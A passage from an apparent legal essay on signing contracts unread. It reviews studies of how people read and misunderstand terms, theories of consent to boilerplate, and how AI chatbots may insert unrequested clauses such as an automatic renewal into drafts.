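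The students were joining a free website, and perhaps they trusted anything their university was involved in. People may read more when more money is at stake. In a survey by Schwarcz and colleagues, 39% of homeowners said they had tried to read the most relevant terms of their home insurance closely. Woodstock Institute's *License to deceive* describes a survey covering six kinds of deal, from software to home loans, in which an average of 67% of consumers admitted that they had not read all the terms, leaving a third who claimed they had.

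Such claims are probably inflated. Bakos and colleagues suspect that people overstate their reading when a researcher asks about it, and the size of the purchase does not easily explain so large a gap between surveys and web logs. Still, in one survey they review, only 4% of law students said they generally read online terms, but almost 60% said that the price, the seller or the type of term might prompt them to. The café owner, with $24,000 at stake, is probably more likely to read than someone buying a $60 program, so we can't infer from the software logs that only one café owner in 500 would open a supply agreement.

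### Understanding what one reads

If people read so little, they may answer questions about a contract incorrectly only because they never saw the clause. In a 2024 study by Roseanna Sommers, which Schwarcz and colleagues review, people received a 28-page bank agreement and read it as they normally would. Fewer than 5% remembered that it mentioned arbitration, and fewer than 1% fully understood what the arbitration clause meant for them. They could have skimmed the agreement, misunderstood it, or both.

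Schwarcz and colleagues tried to isolate misunderstanding by giving people only the relevant passage. They asked about 2,500 American homeowners whether a home insurance policy would cover the losses described to them. One group answered from general knowledge. The other group was asked to read carefully and could see the relevant excerpt from the most common American policy while answering. The four excerpts totaled 756 words. The table gives the share of correct answers in each group, adjusted for differences between the people in them.

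| Loss | Does the policy cover it? | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake damages the house | No | 39% | 72% |
| An earthquake starts a fire that damages the house | Yes | 62% | 37% |
| A customer of the owner's home business slips on the front path | No | 48% | 64% |
| A friend at a small gathering slips on the front path | Yes | 52% | 66% |
| A deck collapses because of termites the owner didn't know about | No | 39% | 20% |
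| A deck collapses after the owner ignored warnings about termites | No | 59% | 60% |
| A switch that the owner had seen spark starts a fire | Yes | 53% | 21% |

The text helped in three scenarios and made no real difference in one. In the other three, it lowered accuracy by roughly 18 to 33 percentage points. Even where it helped most, more than a quarter of readers got the answer wrong.

People may have missed the last line of the earthquake excerpt. The excerpt first excludes losses caused by earth movement, including earthquakes, and the last line restores cover for a fire that results. Someone who stops at the exclusion will correctly conclude that earthquake damage isn't covered, but will wrongly assume the same about the fire. The researchers think that people read until they find what looks like an answer and then stop or skim, though they call this explanation speculative and can't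 tell from their data whether people stopped or skimmed.

Reading also made people more confident in six of the seven scenarios, including some in which it made them less accurate. Seeing the text raised the share who felt confident about the first deck collapse from 32% to 57%, but cut the share who were right by about half. In most scenarios, the confident people in each group were right more often than the others, but the increase in confidence from seeing the text did not reliably show whether the text had helped.

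The café agreement could easily have the same structure. Suppose clause 4 sets a twelve-month term "subject to clause 31", and clause 31 contains the renewal. An owner who stops at clause 4 has found the term they expected and may feel surer of it than an owner who read nothing.

Insurance policies are unusually full of exclusions and exceptions to exclusions, so the results may not carry over to simpler contracts. Earlier research was more encouraging. In three surveys by Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz, replacing ambiguous wording with clearer wording moved people's answers in the right direction, though often by less than the researchers expected. In a 1994 study of mortgages, leases and other contracts, even the best-performing group answered only about half the questions correctly from the original text and about two-thirds from a simplified one. Together, the studies suggest that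 clear drafting helps but that careful readers still make many mistakes.

### Lawyers and people in business

Most of this research covers consumers, but the café owner is buying for a business. The law often assumes that business people can look after themselves, partly because they should be better at reading contracts. Schwarcz and colleagues tested a version of that assumption by looking separately at respondents who had a degree and said, among other things, that they had read and understood their own policy. In all but one scenario, this group did no better than everyone else. But they were homeowners answering a survey, and a company with a purchasing department might do better.

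Lawyers also have trouble understanding contracts. Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson compared about 10 million words of contracts with ordinary English and found that the contracts used uncommon jargon, passive sentences and clauses inserted into the middle of other clauses far more often. In their experiments, lawyers understood and remembered less from contracts written this way than from simplified versions. The lawyers also rated the simplified versions as equally enforceable, so the difficult language doesn't seem to add any legal protection.

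Schwarcz and colleagues misread the policy themselves. Two of them, both professors of insurance law, wrote the first deck scenario as an example of a loss that the policy covers. They reversed their answer after several AI models pointed to a later clause that ruled out cover. They admit that, like many of their respondents, they read until they reached a conclusion and did not take in what followed.

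Many business people in court cases had not read what they signed, including Mrs L'Estrange, Huntington and the manager in the Australian vaccine case. The cases don't show how common this is, because a business that reads a clause and has it removed never ends up in court over it.

### When reading is worth the time

Leaving a contract unread can be rational, because reading takes time and is worthwhile only if the expected saving is larger than the value of that time.

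If the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, the 25 minutes it takes to read the café's draft cost $25. Since the renewal would cost $48,000, reading is worth the time if the owner has more than about a 0.05% chance (25 ÷ 48,000, or one in 1,920) of catching the clause and getting it removed.

That calculation overstates the benefit of reading, because the owner would get coffee in return for the $48,000. Suppose being tied to the roaster for two more years does $5,000 of harm. The break-even chance is then 0.5%. Reading helps only if the draft contains such a clause and the owner finds it, understands it and persuades the roaster to drop it. If one draft in ten contains the clause, the owner has an even chance of understanding it, and the roaster would agree to remove it four times out of five, the overall chance is 4%. Reading then saves $200 on average for $25 of effort. The figures are invented,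 but they would have to be much less favorable to reading before skipping the draft made sense.

The median price of a main product among the retailers in the 2009 version of the software study was $64. The average licence takes nine and a half minutes to read, which is $9.50 of the buyer's time at the same hourly rate. The buyer can't change the licence, so reading it has no chance of getting a bad clause removed, however large the possible loss. Reading can still help the buyer choose another seller or plan around the clause, but those benefits are usually small. If a harsh term has a 1% chance of costing the buyer $200, avoiding it is worth $2, and checking whether a rival's licence is any better would take another $9.50 of the buyer's time.

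Reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks, according to an estimate cited by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*. People can also guess some of what they skip. Ayres and Schwartz (2013), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, found this for many of Facebook's terms.

Shoppers' behaviour roughly fits this account. Bakos and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to open the licences of free programs and of companies with lower revenue, where they might suspect a catch. The same reasoning does not excuse the café owner, who had only a short list of things to check and could still change any of them. Habit may explain the owner's behaviour better than calculation. Someone who has clicked past hundreds of texts that nobody could change may do the same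 with a draft that is negotiable.

None of these studies measured how closely people read a draft that an AI had written at their request. The arithmetic implies that they have more reason to read it than almost any other contract. In variant 1, where the owner's own AI wrote the agreement, the owner could delete the renewal clause before the roaster saw it, so the chance of removing a clause after finding it is close to 100%. But a chatbot can add 1,000 words to a draft in seconds, and the owner needs another four minutes to read each addition of that length.

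### Whether a few readers protect everyone else

Some economists and judges think it matters little that most people don't read contracts. According to the informed-minority hypothesis, if a large enough minority of customers read the terms and refuse to buy on bad ones, and the seller can't tell readers from non-readers, the seller will do better by offering good terms to everyone. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out the argument in 1979, and others have often used it to oppose regulating standard-form contracts.

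A simplified version of the model that Bakos and colleagues use gives the share of customers who must read the terms for good terms to be more profitable than bad ones. A seller charges a price *p*, and good terms cost the seller an extra *c* per customer. A fraction *r* of customers read the terms, and none of them buy if the terms are bad. Ignoring other costs, the seller earns *p* − *c* per potential customer with good terms and (1 − *r*) × *p* with bad ones. Good terms are therefore more profitable only if *r* is greater than *c*/*p*.

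The researchers estimated *c* from what software companies charged for a year of maintenance and support, one of the more valuable things a licence can promise. They put the cost at around 20% of the product's price, so at least 20% of shoppers would have to read the terms. With 1,000 potential customers and a $100 product, a seller offering good terms would earn $80,000. A seller offering bad terms would earn $99,800, losing only the two customers who read them.

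The estimate of *c* is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 100 to change the result. The researchers acknowledge that a very cheap concession, such as a fairer clause on where to bring disputes, might pass the test. The informed-minority hypothesis also requires readers to act on what they learn, and Marotta-Wurgler found that people who read a software licence were equally likely to buy whether or not it was one-sided. The informed minority does not seem to be protecting anyone, at least in this market.

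Sellers do not always write the harshest terms they could. Other studies reviewed by Bakos and colleagues found that many software licences and online shops' terms were milder than the law required. Sellers may hold back because they worry about their reputation or lawsuits, and some waive a harsh term when a customer complains.

AI drafting weakens the hypothesis further, because a careful reader protects other customers only if they all get the same terms. If the roaster generates a new agreement for each café, an owner who spots the renewal clause and has it deleted fixes only that contract. The next café may get a different clause that nobody has read.

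### Presenting terms better

Making terms shorter and clearer helped in the simplest of the British government's experiments, in which people bought a T-shirt and then answered eight questions about the shop's terms. People who had to click a link to see the terms got 3.4 questions right on average, compared with 4.6 for those who also saw a summary of four key terms beside the tick-box. Showing the full text in a scrolling box raised scores by about a quarter.

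The gains mostly disappeared with longer documents. Neither worked examples nor boxes highlighting the user's choices improved scores on a social network's privacy policy of about 1,900 words, and adding icons lowered them by 7.7%. Rewriting a room-rental site's terms in shorter words and sentences made no difference either. When the Behavioural Insights Team cut a mobile phone contract from 1,440 words to 700, people felt more confident that they understood it but did not score significantly better.

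Adding a summary table above the shortened phone contract raised scores by 7.3% on questions that the table answered and lowered them by 6.9% on other questions. People seem to have treated the table as a substitute for the contract. The participants earned money for correct answers, so ordinary customers may well read less carefully than they did.

A summary would help the café owner if it mentioned the renewal. If it listed the price, the quantity and the delivery days but left out the renewal, the owner might be less likely to find clause 31 than with no summary. This is true whether the roaster, a lawyer or an AI wrote the summary.

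### Feeling bound afterwards

People who skip the terms before signing may look at them later, when something goes wrong, and might complain if they find that the seller misled them. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers ran four studies in which people judged stories about a seller who lies to a customer. In each story the written contract contradicts the lie, and the customer signs it without reading.

A lie can release the signer, as the fraud cases showed, but laypeople in the studies, unlike legally trained people, mostly assumed that the customer had consented and that a court would enforce the contract as written. When the fine print supported the seller, whether the seller had lied made little difference to laypeople. The fine print also made them less inclined to sue, complain to the company or post a bad review. Telling them about the laws against deception changed some of their views but did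 not fully remove the fine print's effect.

The participants judged hypothetical stories, and people losing real money may fight harder. Yet for more than twenty years, Vertrue, an American company that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers describe, sold memberships over the phone with a "free trial" and kept charging customers who failed to cancel in time, as the fine print allowed. A court then ordered it to repay nearly $30 million to over 500,000 people.

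These findings weaken the idea that complaints will keep sellers honest, since people who blame themselves for not reading are less likely to complain. They also suggest that in the café, where nobody lied, an owner who discovers the renewal on 3 October may assume the matter is settled and pay for two more years of coffee. The owner might never ask the roaster to drop the clause, even though the roaster didn't request it and might agree to remove it.

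## What a person agrees to by signing unread

Under the duty to read, the renewal in clause 31 binds the café owner unless an exception applies. That doesn't mean the owner agreed to the renewal, because courts may simply have practical reasons for treating people who sign without reading as if they had agreed. Consent is the usual justification for making people keep contracts, so if the owner didn't agree to clause 31, a court needs some other reason to order payment of $48,000.

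Legal scholars disagree widely about what a person agrees to by signing a contract unread. According to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Ching Paper*, views range from holding that people who sign forms consent to everything except the radically unexpected to holding that they consent only to what they specifically negotiated.

### Blanket assent

Karl Llewellyn, the American law professor who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, proposed a middle position in a 1960 passage that Ayres and Schwartz quote. He thought it pointless to look for assent to each clause of a form, because signers give none. In his view, they specifically assent to the type of transaction and the few terms they "dickered" (haggled) over. They also give a blanket assent to "any not unreasonable or indecent terms the seller may have on his form", provided those terms don't alter or gut the reasonable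 meaning of the dickered ones.

Suppose the roaster supplied the agreement, as in variant 2. The parties discussed the coffee, the price and the year. The owner's blanket assent covers a clause on how to report a spoiled delivery, but probably not clause 31. The roaster could argue that the first year runs exactly as discussed and the renewal merely follows it. But someone who agrees to buy coffee for a year usually means that the commitment ends with the year, and clause 31 triples it from $24,000 to $72,000.

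Ayres and Schwartz object that Llewellyn leaves too much to judges, who have no well-developed theory of fairness for terms that people choose freely and that harm no outsiders. Buyers and sellers then can't tell which terms count until a court rules. This is a good objection to the word "unreasonable", but a weaker one to Llewellyn's other limit, because a judge can compare clause 31 with "one year at $2,000 a month" without a theory of fairness.

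Under the objective theory of contract, the meaning of a signature depends on how a reasonable supplier would understand it. People can therefore give blanket assent even though few think "I accept whatever is reasonable" as they sign. When a customer obviously hasn't read the form, no reasonable supplier would take the signature as permission to undo the deal.

### Consent to be bound

Barnett (2002), in *Consenting to Form Contracts*, is friendlier to unread terms and traces much of the hostility towards them to the idea that a contract is a kind of promise, since it seems odd to promise something without knowing what it is. Barnett (2011), in *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent*, argues that the promise theory fails to explain two central parts of contract law: the objective theory and the way courts fill gaps in a contract with terms that nobody promised. Barnett thinks both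 make sense if contracts rest on consent to be legally bound, which people show by their conduct.

People can give that consent without knowing the terms. You might tell a close friend, "Write down what you want me to do, seal it in an envelope, and I'll do it." This promise is risky but intelligible. You can't escape it by complaining that you didn't know what was in the envelope, because you were aware of that when you promised. The promise still has limits. Most people would say it didn't cover a note that read "give me your house".

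Knapp explains that these limits come from the context, and that the terms must not go beyond what the signer could legitimately expect given what the signer does know. Barnett also accepts that courts may scrutinize some form terms more closely than negotiated ones, and endorses the Supreme Court's approach in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991). The Court held passengers to a clause on their ticket that required them to sue in Florida, but said judges should check such clauses for fundamental fairness.

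Knapp worries that if people can consent to terms they haven't seen, they may also be able to consent to terms that don't exist yet, such as whatever a phone company decides to add next year. Knapp thinks a customer who accepts such an arrangement has given "submission" rather than assent, because the company can set almost any terms it likes. Barnett's defenders can reply that the café's agreement was complete before anyone signed it and that the owner could have read it at any time. That reply works for the café but doesn't help much with the phone company, because its customers can't read terms that haven't been written.

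*Defending Form Contract Consent* reaches a conclusion close to Barnett's, arguing that a consumer who chooses to sign without reading has made a reasonable choice, which is enough for consent. The article compares this with medical consent, where the stakes may be higher, and with the old practice of enforcing sealed contracts against people who couldn't read them. It also cites evidence that consumers think they have consented to all the fine print, but this evidence is weak support because they may only be reporting what they believe the law to be.

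### Trust in the scribe

Jewish law has an older rule about signing unread, based on the signer's trust in whoever wrote the document. *The Validity of a Contract When Not All Clauses Were Read*, an article on a rabbinical question-and-answer site, traces it to the Rashba, a leading rabbi in thirteenth-century Barcelona. Someone had signed an acknowledgment of debt in a script he couldn't read. The Rashba presumed that somebody had read it to him first. But even if witnesses proved otherwise, the signature bound him to everything in the document. He had relied on the scribe, and in the Rashba's view, people who rely on someone's trustworthiness resolve to be bound by whatever that person says.

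The Rashba compared signing unread to a case in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law. A husband gives a divorce document to a third party, and the two later disagree about whether it was for safekeeping or for delivery to the wife. The third party's account prevails because the husband knew when he handed over the document that the third party could deliver it, and he accepted that risk. Likewise, someone who signs unread gives the scribe a power and accepts how the scribe uses it. The *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, adopted the rule.

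An obvious objection is that people trust a scribe to write down their deal, not to invent a new one. Later authorities limited the rule in ways that largely meet this objection:

- One authority, Mahariaz Enzil, applied it only where a scribe wrote the document. If a lender brought a document already written and the borrower merely believed the lender, the borrower did not intend to accept everything in it, because the lender was an interested party.
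- The signature does not cover unreasonable terms that people never put in such contracts. If some people do include them, the signer will have a hard time making this argument.
- If the other party admits that the two of them agreed on something different, their agreement prevails over the document. The article mentions clauses that someone copied from an earlier contract and forgot to change.

The rule is still harsh on a signer who has no witnesses and whose opponent admits nothing. Rabbis defended that result by arguing that if people could escape their obligations by saying they hadn't understood, every uneducated person would say so. The Mississippi court that feared for "the value of all contracts" reasoned in much the same way.

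### Unread text as no agreement

Margaret Jane Radin argues that signing or clicking does not amount to agreeing to unread boilerplate. Feldman's *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts* (2014) summarizes the argument of her book *Boilerplate* (2013) before criticizing it. In what Radin calls World A, two parties bargain and each freely consents to the exchange. In World B, consumers enter contracts without knowing it, or without being able to do anything about it, and lose legal rights. Radin acknowledges that the law treats World B documents as valid, but she calls them only "purported contracts" because they lack the voluntary choice that justifies enforcing a contract in World A.

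Feldman replies that Radin is reviving the subjective theory of contract, under which agreement depends on what people privately think. Courts rejected that theory for good reasons. In a passage that Barnett quotes, the philosopher David Hume pointed out that nobody could safely rely on a contract if a secret intention could undo it. Feldman also warns that Radin's approach would cause disruption, since most scholars believe that about 99% of contracts consist largely of standard forms.

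Radin later developed a version with Robin Kar that is less open to this criticism. Their *Pseudo-Contract and Shared Meaning Analysis* (2019) starts from the point that everyone knows recipients rarely read boilerplate and wouldn't understand it if they did, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Kar and Radin Article*. Kar and Radin ask what meaning the parties shared through their communication, so a secret intention doesn't count. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, boilerplate within that shared meaning is part of the agreement. Courts can then look for hidden conflicts between the agreement and other clauses, such as waivers of rights, and separately assess any text that neither belongs to the agreement nor conflicts with it.

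Critics doubt that courts can find an "actual agreement" apart from the parties' outward acts. Clicking "I agree" also communicates something, and a company may argue that it means "I accept whatever is behind this link". Kar and Radin can answer that the meaning of a click depends on what both sides know, including that the customer hasn't followed the link. The dispute is harder to settle for a website than for the café, where two people talked about coffee and a judge can ask what they told each other.

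### Form terms as private law

Other scholars ask what authority the drafter has to set the terms, rather than whether the signer consented to them. A company that uses one form for a million customers has in effect made rules for a million people without being elected to do so. In a 1971 article on standard forms and lawmaking power, David Slawson proposed regulating such forms like the rules of a government agency. As Ayres and Schwartz describe the proposal, sellers could use a term only after it had survived public notice and comment. Similarly, an agency in Israel sometimes screens form contracts in advance and strikes out or amends terms it considers unfair.

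Todd Rakoff would leave it to courts to judge unread terms but reverse Llewellyn's presumption that such a term is enforceable unless something is wrong with it. Under Rakoff's approach, courts would refuse to enforce "invisible" terms unless the drafter showed that they serve legitimate purposes of the contract. A roaster relying on clause 31 in variant 2 would have to explain why a one-year coffee deal needs a two-year renewal.

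Ayres and Schwartz object that both proposals address the wrong problem. If customers are informed, rational and under no pressure, their consent should bind them unless a term harms outsiders, so regulators should make sure customers are informed and not regulate the terms themselves. Slawson and Rakoff could reply that such customers are rare, since few people open standard terms and many who read them misunderstand them. Ayres and Schwartz agree that getting people to read everything is hopeless, but they think people already know much of what their contracts contain.

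### Terms that match expectations

Ayres and Schwartz argue that customers can consent to a term without reading it if they correctly expect it. Someone who buys a new car may never read the warranty, but still knows that it will run out and that it doesn't promise a new car if the stereo breaks. People learn about contracts from friends, past purchases and other sources. Problems arise from "term optimism", where customers expect better terms than they get, as when homeowners wrongly believe that their insurance covers floods.

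Sellers have little reason to correct this kind of mistake. If café owners wrongly assume that the contract has no renewal, the roaster gains customers by keeping quiet. The roaster would hurry to correct a mistaken fear of a long renewal, because that fear would lead some owners to refuse to sign.

Ayres and Schwartz would therefore require mass-market sellers to survey their customers periodically. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would be enforceable even if the seller put it in the fine print. A worse term would be enforceable only if the seller disclosed it in a warning box with a standard border supplied by the government. The box would list terms in order of their importance to customers, and sellers could not include terms that customers already expect.

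Suppose that the roaster uses one form with 201 cafés and asks each how long the contract could bind it. If 120 answer twelve months and 81 answer three years, the median is twelve months, and the 24-month renewal needs a warning. If the numbers were reversed, the median would be three years, and the roaster could enforce the renewal without a warning, even against the 81 cafés that expected to be free after a year.

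Ayres and Schwartz tried the idea on Facebook by surveying 242 users about what they expected from the site's terms and comparing the answers with the actual agreement. Many terms matched or exceeded users' expectations, but several were worse than most users expected. For example, users were too optimistic about the privacy of their "public" posts. Under the proposal, Facebook could enforce the terms that were worse than expected only if it put them in a warning box.

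The survey suggests that a warning box could be short, at least for a service people use often, though customers probably know less about a mortgage or a first supply contract. It also illustrates a weakness of the median, since a term that most users expect can still surprise a large minority. Ayres and Schwartz admit that letting a representative customer's knowledge stand in for everyone's is a radical step, but they can fairly reply that the duty to read already binds people to terms that hardly anyone expects. Expectations can also fall, which is a harder problem. If every roaster adopted a 24-month renewal, café owners would eventually learn to expect it, and it would become enforceable even though it was no fairer than before.

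### Being bound and choosing the terms

Signing a contract involves two easily confused decisions, whether to be bound and what to be bound to. In *Lewis v. Great Western Railway*, an old English case that Ayres and Schwartz quote, the court thought it absurd that a person could sign a railway company's document and then disown it. It said the signer "must know that he signs it for some purpose" and must understand that it governs the parties' rights. This is good evidence that the signer decided to be bound, but little evidence that the signer chose the terms.

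*Contract as Exchange* makes a related argument that people mainly care about choosing which goods and services they buy, not the terms on which they buy them. The café owner chose to buy coffee and to have a written agreement with the roaster. Everyone in this debate can accept that the owner made both choices. Even Radin's point about consumers who enter contracts without knowing it doesn't apply to someone who asked for a contract and signed it.

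The scholars disagree about which terms a person accepts by deciding to be bound. Barnett includes unknown terms within the limits of the context, and Llewellyn includes unread terms that leave the deal intact. The scribe rule treats the signer as having let someone else choose the terms. Kar and Radin limit the agreement to what the parties communicated. So a person who calls the AI the effective author of clause 31 is claiming that the AI chose the term, and can consistently accept that the owner chose to be bound.

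### Who the drafter is supposed to be

Nearly all these arguments assume that a person or company wrote the terms for a reason. In *Consumer Form Contracting in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, Leib and Eigen (2017) cite the sociologist of law Marc Galanter's observation that form contracts are written by "repeat players", who have done the same deal many times and can use that experience to prepare for the next one. Leib and Eigen add that in a typical online sale no human at the company knows who the customer is. The company still knows its own terms, or could easily find out.

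Signers can guess whose interests a supplier's form will serve and treat it with suspicion. They can also rely on a drafter who has a reputation to protect. The article on the scribe rule describes a community that signed a rabbi's contract without reading it. The community thought it had agreed to pay him twenty gold coins a week for three years, but the text, in the rabbi's own handwriting, set no end date. The Chatam Sofer, a prominent later authority, ruled for the rabbi, partly because he reasoned that the rabbi would not have dared to write something false in a public matter where people were bound to find out.

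A party that makes many similar contracts is also likely to know which terms signers would refuse. Under section 211(3) of the Restatement, a term in a standard-form contract is not part of the agreement if the other party had reason to believe the signer would not have agreed knowing it was there. Ayres and Schwartz would require sellers to ask consumers what terms they expect.

### When the drafter is the signer's own tool

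In variant 1, a chatbot wrote clause 31 for the owner. The chatbot isn't a party to the deal and gains nothing from two more years of coffee sales. The company that runs it has interests and a reputation, but has never heard of the café. The roaster gains from the clause but didn't write it and hasn't read it.

Barnett's account at first looks worse for the owner here than in variant 2, because the roaster sees the owner sign the owner's own draft, and people normally want what their own drafts contain. The owner might answer that a clause harmful to the café is more surprising in a draft from the café's own software than in a supplier's form. But the roaster can't see what the owner expected from the software, and hidden expectations don't count under the objective theory.

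Barnett accepts two exceptions that could help the owner. The parties' shared understanding prevails over the apparent meaning of their words, and a party who knows what the other meant can't rely on that apparent meaning. If the owner and the roaster both thought the commitment would end in December, the owner has a good argument. The argument is weaker if the roaster never thought about what would happen after the first year.

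The envelope example is also somewhat less persuasive in variant 1. A friend keeps such a promise because the other friend wants whatever is written inside, but in variant 1 the owner's machine has written something that neither party asked for.

The scribe rule fits variant 1 more closely, because the owner chose the tool, told it about the deal and relied on it to write the agreement. According to the article on the rule, people who pay a lawyer to draft their contract certainly can't claim afterwards that they didn't understand it. A chatbot is a less reliable scribe, but an owner who ignores the provider's warnings about mistakes has arguably accepted more risk. The limit on documents supplied by an interested party doesn't help the owner, since the draft came from the owner's side. It would help the roaster if the chatbot had added a clause that hurt the roaster. The owner's best hope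 is the exception for a different agreement, because an honest roaster would admit that they had talked about one year.

Slawson's and Rakoff's proposals need more adjustment. A contract for one café isn't legislation, although it would begin to resemble legislation if a popular chatbot gave thousands of small businesses the same renewal clause. Rakoff puts the burden of justifying a term on the drafter, which in variant 1 would require the owner to defend a clause they want to escape. It makes more sense to put the burden on whoever wants to enforce the term. The roaster could say that a long renewal helps it plan bean purchases, but not that anyone included the clause for that purpose.

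Ayres and Schwartz's proposal has a similar problem. The owner didn't expect clause 31, so by their test the owner did not consent to it. But they would make the seller responsible for warning the owner, and this seller doesn't know about the clause or knowingly profit from the owner's optimism. The chatbot also wrote the text for one deal, so there is no median customer to ask about it.

Radin's complaint about companies that take away their customers' rights doesn't apply, because the roaster hasn't done that. But there is even less consent here than in Radin's examples, since neither side chose the clause. Radin's suggestion in *Boilerplate* to treat abusive boilerplate as a defective product also fits AI drafting well, because in variant 1 the clause did come from a product. The owner would then have a claim against the AI company, but the roaster could still try to enforce the renewal.

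Llewellyn, like Kar and Radin, offers the owner a more direct answer by comparing the clause with the deal. Llewellyn wrote about a seller's form, but whether a clause guts the terms the parties discussed doesn't depend on who wrote it. Kar and Radin would ask what the owner and the roaster communicated to each other, and neither communicated anything about a renewal. On either approach, the owner agreed to a year of coffee and probably to some ordinary clauses about delivery and payment, but not to another 24 months.

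To win on that basis, the owner would need a court to consider the conversation with the roaster. Many written agreements contain a merger clause, which states that the document is the complete agreement and makes it harder to rely on anything the parties said beforehand. If the chatbot added a merger clause that nobody read, the clause could still keep out the conversation, which is the best evidence against clause 31.

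## What AI systems put into the contracts they draft

In variant 1, the chatbot added clause 31 although neither the owner nor the roaster had asked for a renewal. How the clause got into the contract partly determines whether it makes sense to call the chatbot its author.

### From a request to a document

Suppose a café owner types, "Please draft a supply agreement between my café and a local roaster: coffee at $2,000 a month for one year," and the AI produces a 6,000-word draft. The request is 20 words long, so the draft has 300 words for each word of instruction.

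The model also receives text that the owner didn't type. Chatbot providers normally put hidden standing instructions before the user's request. These mostly cover tone, layout and safety, though a company that sells a drafting tool could also use them to tell the model which side to favour. The software then adds any attached files and earlier messages. Professional tools may supply a template, or search a library of past contracts and insert relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation). The café owner attached nothing, so the model has only those 20 words about the deal.

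As Mik explains, the provider first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. Further training on examples and human ratings makes it better at carrying out requests. When the owner's request arrives, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, given all the words so far, or P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁). (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the document is complete. Many current systems also write a plan first or revise the draft afterwards, producing the plan and revisions in the same way.

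A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a word other than the most likely one. Suppose a draft has reached "This agreement renews automatically for a further", and the model gives "12 months" a probability of 80% and "24 months" a probability of 5% (invented figures). If the software picks in proportion to these probabilities, about one draft in 20 will contain the longer renewal, compared with almost none at the lowest temperature.

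The owner could therefore submit the same request twice and get two different renewal clauses. Mik adds that people generally can't establish why a model produced a particular provision. If asked why it chose 24 months, the chatbot would probably give a sensible commercial reason, but that reason might have nothing to do with how the number got into the draft.

### What the owner asked for and what the model added

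The table shows how a draft like the café's might combine the owner's request with material from the model.

| Subject | From the owner's request | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Coffee | How to report and replace a spoiled delivery |
| Price | $2,000 a month | Payment dates and interest on late payments |
| Duration | One year | Renewal for 24 months unless a party gives 90 days' notice |
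| Liability | Nothing | A limit on what each side can claim |
| Disputes | Nothing | Which law applies and where to sue |
| Earlier conversations | Nothing | A merger clause |

Most of these additions fill gaps. The owner and the roaster had no view about interest on late payments, for example, and covering it probably makes the contract more useful. Clause 31 is different because it changes the meaning of an answer the owner had already given about duration.

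The model may have combined parts of different contracts. A 24-month renewal is normal in a contract whose first term is also 24 months. If the model took the first term from the owner's request and the renewal from the pattern of longer contracts, each part would look normal, and a reader would have to compare them to notice that the renewal is twice as long as the first term.

### The masking experiment

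A model that fills in so much has to guess what the parties would want. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how well people and models can do this. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had agreed to, described a dispute that the term would settle, and asked readers to work out the answer from the rest of the document. They knew the hidden term, so they could mark each answer right or wrong.

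The main experiment used three contracts from American court files, which the researchers chose partly because models were unlikely to have seen them in training:

- A rapper cancelled a concert after a fall. The hidden term gave his booking agency its commission anyway, unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker settled with his employer without consulting the lawyers he had just hired. The hidden term entitled the lawyers to their full percentage fee.
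- A bottle manufacturer made 110,000 extra bottles because a tea company had forecast that it would need them. The hidden term let the manufacturer charge for them.

Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The readers were 465 laypeople, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. The researchers also ran six leading models 20 times each.

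Laypeople chose the right answer 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and models 88%. The difference between lawyers and laypeople was not statistically significant. The models' advantage was largest on the booking contract, where laypeople scored 32% and the leading models more than 90%.

Lawyers did worse than laypeople on the bottle contract. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company owed money only for bottles it had ordered with a signed purchase order. Arbel and Hoffman think this is probably the usual arrangement in the industry, so experience seems to have led the lawyers to assume the standard term instead of the one these parties had chosen.

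The models made a similar mistake on a follow-up question about the price of the extra bottles. The hidden term allowed the manufacturer to charge the current market price, or the cost of materials plus storage. In all 84 runs where a model answered the first question correctly, it got the follow-up wrong, nearly always by choosing the price listed in section 1 of the contract.

Arbel and Hoffman then changed the information they gave the models and tested the models on 119 other commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the American securities regulator in 2025 or 2026.

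| What the models had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts with one term hidden | 88% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Only the titles of the three contracts and the questions | 68% |
| The 119 other contracts, each with one term hidden | 87% |
| Those of the 119 in which the hidden term was the usual one | 94% |
| Those of the 119 in which the hidden term departed from the usual one | 60% |

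The last two figures are rough because a model sorted the 119 terms into usual and unusual, but they fit the other results. The models did best on highly standardized documents such as promissory notes (98%) and worst on terms that parties tend to negotiate, such as indemnities (61%), which are promises to cover someone else's losses. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which seems to have reversed a convention. One was a licence that let its holder pass the rights on to anyone without asking the owner.

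Arbel and Hoffman point out that 60% is still higher than the result for any group of people they tested. The comparison is loose because those people saw only the three original contracts, so nobody knows how they would have done on the unusual ones.

### From predicting terms to drafting them

The experiment tested prediction, so any lesson for drafting is an inference. A model that drafts a contract is also predicting text. If the request doesn't specify a term, the model has little to go on except what such contracts usually contain, so it will tend to supply the usual term. That works well if the parties would have wanted that term, but badly if their deal is unusual and they haven't said so.

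The test that gave the models only a title and a question is the closest to the café owner's short request. The models did about as well without the contracts as with them on the lawyers' fee and the bottles, but fell almost to the level of guessing on the booking contract, which was less typical. A model can apparently use the details of an unusual deal when it has them, but can't infer them from a title.

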